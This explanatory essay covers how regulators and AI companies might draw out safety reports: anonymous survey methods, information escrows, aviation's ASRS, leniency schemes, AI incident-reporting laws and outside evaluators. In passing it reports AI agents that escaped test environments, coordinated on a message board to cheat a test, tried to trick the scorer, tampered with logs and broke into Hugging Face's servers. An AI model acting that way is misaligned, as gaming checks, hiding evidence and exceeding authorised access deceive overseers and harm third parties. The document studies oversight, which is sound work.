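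The method can also help find the truth when most people are wrong. Most Americans say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect to be outnumbered, so "no" is surprisingly common. Prelec and two colleagues reported in 2017 that choosing the surprisingly common answer led to about a fifth fewer errors than following the majority. Hanson points out in *Surprising Popularity* that, unlike a prediction market, the method doesn't require anyone to learn the truth later, so people could apply it even to moral questions.

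An AI company could use the truth serum to detect that some employees know something their colleagues don't. If 30% have seen an alarming result and realise that the others haven't, they will answer "yes" and predict that few others will, so "yes" will be more common than predicted. But if everyone already knows that 30% of the staff are pessimists, the pessimists and their colleagues will both predict about 30%, and the result will match the predictions. Separating private knowledge from a well-known difference of opinion in this way is probably the truth serum's most useful feature for AI, though nobody seems to have tried it at an AI company. It works only when the better-informed people understand what the others are missing. On a question about technology that does not exist yet, it may show only what staff believe.

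### Answering with a coin

People in AI companies prefer to speak anonymously. AIWI has documented 16 insiders who raised concerns anonymously and six who did so under their own names. *Call on AI Companies*, from the campaign to get companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes one employee who found it uncomfortable even to ask about her company's reporting procedures. Another expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Promising these people confidentiality may not be enough, because they would still have to trust whoever collects their answers.

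In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, a method that requires much less trust. In his version, a spinner determined which of two opposite statements a person responded to, and the interviewer did not see which. A simpler version uses a coin. Suppose a company asks 200 employees whether they have a serious safety concern that management has not addressed. Each employee tosses a coin in private, answers truthfully if it lands heads and says "yes" if it lands tails.

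If 60% say "yes", about 50 percentage points come from tails. The other 10 come from the half of employees who tossed heads, so the share with a concern is

**(60% − 50%) ÷ 0.5 = 20%**

That is about 40 people. All 40 said "yes", and so did about 80 of the other 160, so only about one in three "yes" answers came from someone with a concern. An employee whose manager sees her "yes" can say it was due to the coin toss.

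This protection makes the company's estimate less precise. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) ÷ 0.5, or about 14 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 34%. If the company asked the 200 employees directly and all were honest, the margin would be 5.5 points. With coins, it would have to ask 1,200 people to get the same margin. A device that forces a "yes" only a quarter of the time would cut the margin to 9 points, but a "yes" would then be true half the time.

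A less precise estimate can still be better. If half of the 40 worried employees lied when asked directly, the company would estimate that 10% were worried, with a margin of about 4 points, and would be fairly confident in a range that excludes the true figure.

Evidence is mixed on whether people trust the coin enough to answer truthfully. Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro checked several survey methods against the result of a 2011 referendum on abortion in Mississippi. Direct questions badly underestimated the vote against the measure, and randomised response came much closer. But Gerty Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues reviewed studies in 2005 in which researchers already knew the truth about each person, and found that 38% of people still gave false answers under randomised response, compared with 42% in ordinary interviews.

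Randomised response can backfire. Leslie John and colleagues found in 2018 that it sometimes produced lower estimates than direct questions, because people with nothing to admit refused to say "yes" when the device told them to, fearing that others would take it as a confession. An engineer who has no concerns but wants a promotion might do the same.

Small groups are a harder problem. In a safety team of 20, the coin method has a margin of error of 43 points, which makes it useless. It also cannot detect something that only a few people know. If three of the 200 employees have discovered that someone switched off a monitor, they raise the expected share of "yes" answers from 50% to 50.75%, which is too small a change to notice. Randomised response is good for measuring widespread worries, such as pressure to skip tests. Even then, a regulator who learns that 20% of employees have a concern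 does not know which system to inspect. More specific questions would help, but each would have to be about something that many employees could have seen.

### Noise that protects the person who reports

A regulator's response can identify a whistleblower even if her message stays secret. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies a wrongdoer who threatens to punish a witness if the authorities intervene. If the authorities intervene only when she reports, the intervention reveals that she reported, so the threat keeps her quiet. The published version, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), concludes that if authorities respond too readily to reports, they will stop receiving them.

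The remedy is to act on only some reports and sometimes to act without one. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular engineer will report him. The regulator inspects 50% of the time after a report and 30% of the time without one. An inspection then raises the manager's estimate that she reported him to

**(0.1 × 50%) ÷ (0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 30%) = 16%**

If he punishes her after every inspection, then about five times in six he will be punishing her even though she kept quiet. His threat also gives her less reason to stay silent, since silence no longer protects her.

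Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that authorities intervene rarely at first, wait for people to start reporting, and then intervene more often without making each intervention more revealing. The regulator in the example could begin by inspecting 5% of the time after a report and 3% of the time without one. The manager would learn exactly as much from an inspection as before, because the ratio between the two rates is the same.

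Ignoring half of all reports would be hard to defend if one of the ignored reports concerned AI agents that were breaking out of a test environment. Because there are few frontier developers, a regulator could instead visit each of them every month, whether or not it had received any reports, and use reports only to decide what to examine. Inspectors would also have to examine several other systems, or the developer could infer from their questions what had been reported.

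The same idea can improve surveys. In randomised response, a coin flip determines whether an employee must say "yes" regardless of the truth, but an employee under pressure to say "no" can ignore the coin. In *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, Sylvain Chassang and Christian Zehnder therefore had a computer change some answers after people had given them, a method they call hard garbling. Some "yes" answers will then be recorded even if everyone says "no", so a manager can't reliably punish people for saying "yes". In their laboratory experiments, hard garbling brought out more information than direct questions, although randomised response also worked better than their theory predicted.

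The best field evidence comes from *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), for which Laura Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues telephoned workers at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh and asked about their managers. Some workers answered directly, while others knew that the survey would automatically record a random share of answers as complaints. The researchers subtracted these artificial complaints to estimate how many were real.

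| Behaviour | Reported when asked directly | Increase with hard garbling | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 45% | about 14% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% | about 6% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% | about 7% |

Removing the information that identified a worker's team made no significant difference. This suggests that workers trusted noise they could understand more than a promise about what the researchers would delete. Some of the extra complaints could be false, but workers had little to gain from making one up, because the survey did not lead to individual managers being punished.

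An AI company could have an outside body run such a survey. If a computer changed 20% of "no" answers to "yes" and 20% of the 200 employees had a concern, the survey would record 36% "yes" answers. Just over half of those would be genuine, and the margin of error would be about 8 points. That is much better than the coin, but the survey still cannot detect a fact that only three people know. Adding noise to the answers also does not hide who supplied a document. If an engineer attaches a test log that only six people have opened, her employer can look up those six.

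### Holding a report until someone else makes one

Some people would report a danger if they knew others would too. *Information Escrows* (Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic, 2012) proposes that a person deposit an allegation with a trusted intermediary, who keeps it sealed until a set number of others make a matching one. She avoids the risk of going first, and her allegation is more credible because she made it before she could have heard about the others.

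Callisto, a non-profit service for reporting sexual assault, brought this idea to American colleges in 2015. A student could write a time-stamped account and ask Callisto to send it to the college only if another student named the same attacker. Callisto said that victims who visited its site were about five times as likely to report the assault to their college as those who didn't, and that about 15% of those who used the matching service found a match. The fivefold difference probably exaggerates Callisto's effect, since victims who visit a reporting site are already thinking about reporting. Callisto later stopped sending matched accounts to colleges. It now puts matched users in touch with a counsellor who explains their legal options, and the users decide what to do.

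An escrow can also delay or block a warning. Suppose five engineers have seen an alarming result and each has a 20% chance of reporting it openly. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the escrow releases reports only after two engineers have filed them, and the engineers are no more willing to use it than to report openly, the chance of a release is 26%. To match open reporting, the escrow would have to double each engineer's chance of reporting, to about 40%. If only one engineer has seen the result, the escrow will never release her report, so she should be able to set a date on which the report goes to a regulator anyway.

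Requiring several accusers can also change how wrongdoers behave. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, showed that someone who faces severe punishment has a reason not to abuse several people, since more victims mean more accusers. A victim then has reason to think she is the only one, and each person's decision to report depends on whether others will. In their model, reports can therefore convey almost no information, and abuse can be common. One of their remedies is to reduce the punishment. AI dangers differ because many people can witness the disabling of a single monitor, and anyone who sees it should think it more likely that others have too. Witnesses still need to coordinate, however, and employees with a shared grievance could agree to deposit the same false report.

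Matching reports is harder for AI risks than for sexual assault, where reports can be matched by the attacker's name. One engineer may describe a fault in a monitoring system and another a suspicious gap in the logs, without either realising that they have the same cause. An escrow could ask them to choose from a list of systems and types of danger. The categories would have to be narrow enough to keep unrelated reports from matching, but broad enough that related ones still match.

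Two reports from a team of six are also easy to trace once they are released. An engineer could reduce that risk by telling a regulator where to look and leaving out evidence that only she could have supplied. For example, suggesting that the regulator check the monitoring settings for internal agents would expose her less than sending a copy of the settings. This works only if the inspectors have enough access and skill to find the fault themselves.

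The choice of intermediary affects legal protection. A regulator could run an escrow for AI companies, because whistleblower laws already protect many reports to officials. Employees might trust a charity more, but it would hold confidential information without the same legal protection, and a court could order it to hand over the reports.

### Surveys of AI company staff

AIWI has invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey about safety concerns and what prevents people from raising them. It developed the questions with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved them. Every question is optional, so respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI advises them to use a personal device. AIWI also says it won't rank companies, which removes one reason for respondents to make their employer look better or worse.

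AIWI's survey relies on ordinary anonymity and does not mention randomised response or added noise. To keep out people who don't work at these companies, AIWI asks trivial questions that only an insider could answer and monitors metadata about how people complete the survey, even though it promises elsewhere to collect no metadata. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results seem to have appeared yet. No published survey of AI company staff seems to use randomised response, hard garbling or a truth serum.

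The polls that do exist are much weaker. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a Movchan Agency poll in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity. "AI workers" may include many people who have never worked for a frontier developer, and a concern about accuracy could be as minor as an exaggerated sales claim. People who have felt silenced may also be more likely to answer such a poll.

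A frontier developer with 2,000 employees could get a far better estimate by having an outside body ask all of them the same few questions every quarter. With the coin method, the margin of error would be a little over 4 percentage points if 20% had a concern and everyone replied. The company would have to agree in advance to publish the results, since it could otherwise withhold an alarming figure.

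## Which institutions make reporting bad news routine?

A survey can show that many employees are worried, but fixing a danger usually requires a detailed report to someone who can act on it. American pilots and other aviation workers file more than 100,000 such reports a year, often about their own mistakes. AI companies must now report some serious incidents to governments, and a few have given outside evaluators access. But the legal requirements don't cover many near misses, and the companies still control most of what evaluators see and publish.

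### How pilots report their own mistakes

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood their instructions for approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines (NASA, 2021). In December a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme five months later. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA realised that people would not trust a programme run by the agency that could punish them. So in 1976 it asked NASA to receive the reports. The FAA still pays for the programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

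NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the Aviation Safety Reporting System handles a report. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends it online or by post. Two analysts read it within five working days and may phone the sender for details. If they see a hazard, they can warn the airport, the airline or the FAA without naming anyone. NASA returns the part of the form with the sender's name, which the sender can keep as proof of reporting, and eventually destroys the original. Reports that analysts study in detail go into a public database without identifying information. NASA says it has never exposed a sender's identity.

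The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except for accidents and crimes, which the programme excludes. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend her licence if:

- she broke the rule by accident;
- the case did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA had not found her in violation during the previous five years;
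- she sent her report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have noticed it.

This makes filing a report a form of insurance. Suppose a pilot strays from her assigned altitude, the FAA has a 10% chance of noticing, and a suspension would cost her $15,000. Her expected loss is $1,500. She can remove that risk by spending half an hour on a report, which cannot itself get her into trouble. She therefore has a selfish reason to file it even if she doubts that anyone will act on it.

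NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year, it had received more than two million reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or one for every 278 reports. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted "X" that crews might miss in bad weather. After another, the FAA agreed to correct a chart that showed a holding pattern in the wrong direction.

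The evidence that ASRS prevents accidents is much weaker. NASA can point to hazards that somebody fixed, but nobody knows which of them would have caused a crash, and aircraft, training and radar all improved over the same decades. The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger. It fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that the reports are not a valid statistical sample, although people often treat them as one.

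Reading the reports also takes money. Some time before 2018, the director told InvestigateWest that the programme's funding had been flat since 1997. Her team of about 10 part-time experts looked at every report but fully processed only 20%.

### Why cartels confess and polluters report themselves

Companies that fix prices have much more to hide than a pilot who strayed from her assigned altitude. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised immunity from prosecution to the first cartel member that confesses and meets its conditions, while the others can still face large fines.

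Suppose two companies would each make another $50 million from their cartel. If both stay silent, there is a 20% chance that officials catch them and fine each $100 million, so each expects to gain $50 million − $20 million = $30 million. A company whose partner confesses first loses $100 million. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first and expects to lose $50 million. Let p be the chance that the partner confesses. Confession is then better when

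**−50p > 30(1 − p) − 100p**

This is true when p is above 37.5%. The company only has to distrust its partner enough, even if it feels no guilt and does not expect officials to find the cartel without help.

The effect of leniency is hard to measure because nobody can count undiscovered cartels. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, partly solved this problem by tracking the number of discoveries over 20 years. Suppose 100 cartels exist and officials catch 10% of them a year. If leniency raises the rate to 16%, discoveries first rise from 10 to 16. If it also deters new cartels until only 50 are left, discoveries then fall to eight. Miller found this pattern in American cases. His estimates imply that leniency raised the detection rate by about 62% and cut the rate at which cartels formed by about 59%, though these figures depend on his model of how cartels behave.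 The European Commission's first leniency programme, from 1996, does not seem to have made collusion harder.

Leniency for the first party to confess would rarely help with AI risks, because a developer that hides a bad test result on its own has no partner who might confess first. It could help if several developers agreed to keep quiet about a flaw that all their models shared.

Reduced penalties for self-reporting suit a company acting alone better. Under its audit policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a company's fine if the company finds a violation through systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and repairs the damage. If the company reports and repairs a violation it found without such checks, the agency can cut that part of the fine by 75%.

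A discount on the fine for confessing works only if the share of the fine that remains is smaller than the chance of being caught. If a company faces a $10 million fine and a 20% chance that the regulator will find out, silence costs it $2 million on average. With a 75% discount, confessing costs $2.5 million, so the company stays silent, but with a full waiver it would confess. A regulator that rarely catches anyone therefore has to waive almost the entire fine.

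The environmental policy is a useful model for AI because it gives the larger discount to companies that looked for problems, which weakens the motive to avoid testing. A state could likewise give a larger discount to a developer that searches its old test records, as Anthropic did in July 2026, and reports what it finds.

| | Why people or companies report | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation reporting | cheap insurance against a penalty | the person broke the rule deliberately |
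| Cartel leniency | fear that a partner will confess first | nobody else shares the secret |
| Credit for self-reporting | fear that the regulator will find out anyway | the regulator seldom catches anyone |

### What AI companies must report

California, New York and the European Union have gone further than offering forgiveness and require AI developers to report some incidents.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
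|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | "critical safety incidents" | close to California's definition | "serious incidents", such as deaths, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "without undue delay"; 2–15 days for companies that signed the EU's code of practice |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | a new office in the Department of Financial Services | the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
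| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | in force | takes effect on 1 January 2027 | in force, with fines possible since August 2026 |

SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. The first two are the theft or alteration of a model's weights and the loss of control of a model, and each counts only if it causes death or injury. The third is actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

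The Hugging Face attack shows how much this leaves out. Nobody was hurt, so a duty to report would probably have depended on the fourth kind. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents tried to trick the program that scored their test and to tamper with logs. A regulator could call that deceiving the developer. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the agents were cheating on a test, which did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. Anthropic's three intrusions would be even harder to fit into the definition.

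If SB 53's definition of a reportable incident had included every escape from a test environment, OpenAI would have had to report the escapes its staff saw in late May. The report would have been due by about the middle of June, more than three weeks before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers.

California exempts these reports from its public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies. European officials also have to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive.

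Federal bills could widen or replace these duties. Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would cover models that try to evade human oversight or resist being shut down, even if no one is hurt. Developers would have seven days to report incidents to the Department of Commerce, which would have to inform leaders in Congress of the most serious ones within 48 hours, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

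The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July with Democratic support, would require incident reports and independent audits. It grew out of a broader draft that would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer that concealed an incident for 30 days could have owed up to $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53.

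The main dispute is over what would happen to state laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the office of Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic supporter. Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill to displace only state laws that are less strict and to require companies to report more incidents. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Neither bill is law, so the state duties still apply for now. Both bills will expire in early January unless Congress passes them first.

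### Who checks the company's account?

A company with a duty to report chooses what to investigate and then writes its own account of events. Outside evaluators can correct that account only if they can see the evidence and publish what they find.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 was an early test of this kind of reporting. Two METR researchers and Greenblatt found that, during the week OpenAI had asked them to study, about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and developed a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. According to the published report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

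OpenAI still changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public data, according to a Reuters story that RBC-Ukraine summarised. The researchers said their main conclusions remained. That is reassuring about the facts, but many readers see only the headline and opening paragraph, so a change of emphasis can alter what most people learn.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that embedded evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story carried by the Indian Express, reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the negotiations. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not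 accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek the right to approve full reports.

Ten days later Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and nearly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company know. The six still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access.

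| Level | What evaluators see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit) | what they need for one narrow question | only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | more information | their findings, with limited redactions that they can publicly dispute |
| Third (METR) | nearly what an employee sees | much the same as at the second level |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its central estimate was that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its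 analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers.

METR disclosed this and listed what it could and could not discuss, so readers know how far they are relying on its word, though they still cannot check the reasoning. The conflict will be hard to avoid, because information about why a model improves so quickly is useful both to people judging the danger and to the developer's rivals.

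### Who pays, and who can say no

An evaluator that depends on a company can please it without lying, by choosing a milder headline, leaving out a finding it is only fairly sure of, or avoiding the question most likely to cause a dispute.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, found that these auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors working under these rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the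 standard, and the factories then polluted less.

AI evaluators work under something closer to the usual system, because AI companies choose them. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the evaluation work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess.

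METR is in a stronger position. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to its *Featured Research* page. In August 2026 METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Donor funding removes one source of pressure, but METR could do little of this work if developers withdrew its access.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Unlike Anthropic, however, a bank cannot choose its inspectors or send them away. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues, which OpenAI's employees may be reluctant to do after the October dismissals.

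The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September does little to change who controls audits. The signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary and doesn't clearly explain how to conduct the reviews. A legal audit requirement is harder to abandon, and Illinois's frontier safety law includes one. The more specific June draft of the federal bill would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Even that draft let each developer hire its own auditor. Gujarat's experience suggests that a regulator should assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers.

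### What would carry over from aviation

The simplest practice to copy is keeping the body that receives reports separate from the one that punishes. A neutral body could take reports from engineers as well as companies, and warn other developers before they make the same mistake. METR has already tried something similar for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine the risks from agents they use internally. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents and now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious to outside investigators.

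Anonymity would be much harder in AI than in aviation. A pilot's report is one of about 100,000 a year, and many crews could have flown the same approach. Only a handful of companies train frontier models. If a report described 1,200 test agents sharing an improvised message board, people in the industry would soon guess the developer, and its managers could guess which team had written the report. The neutral body could delay publication, combine similar cases or send the technical details only to other developers' safety teams, but each of these would leave the public with less information.

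AI companies have no agreed definition of a near miss. Pilots are assigned altitudes and runways, so they usually know when they have strayed. It is less clear whether an AI agent has done anything wrong if it finds a password during a test and does not use it. A workable rule might require companies to file a report whenever an agent acts outside the systems its developer has authorised it to use, even if it does no damage. Companies with better monitoring would then report more cases, so officials should not rank companies by the number of reports.

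Pilots also have an incentive to report mistakes because they may be on board when another crew repeats them. AI engineers mostly lack this incentive. The immunity also covers only accidental violations, whereas OpenAI's staff chose to let a test continue after an alarm on 27 June, and a company that releases a model it knows to be dangerous also acts deliberately. Forgiving such decisions in return for a report would remove much of the reason to make them carefully.

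Companies will also worry that competitors will study their reports and that victims' lawyers will quote them in court. Congress addressed similar worries about cyberattacks with a 2015 law that protects companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about attacks, and the draft bill of June 2026 would have renewed it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). The law would probably cover reports about a hijacked agent, but it might not cover reports about a model that misleads its own developer.

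Supporters of confidential reporting argue that developers who can't report a problem privately often won't report it at all. If a developer expects a lawsuit and bad headlines after every report, it will define incidents narrowly and do little to look for them. Other developers will then learn about a danger only when it harms someone.

Critics reply that a confidential system protects the companies with the worst records. Customers cannot tell which companies to avoid, voters cannot tell whether regulators are doing their jobs, and people who were harmed may never find out why. A regulator that keeps years of alarming reports private may also come to see the companies' embarrassment as its own. These objections are stronger for AI than for aviation, because a frontier model can endanger people who never chose to use it.

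American aviation handles this conflict by treating accidents differently from near misses. NASA keeps names out of reports about mistakes that hurt nobody, while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes its findings, including the airline's name. Courts may not admit the Board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which lets its investigators be blunt, although victims can still sue using other evidence. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could report in confidence that its agents had escaped a test environment. If the agents broke into someone else's servers, an independent investigator would publish a full account and name the company.
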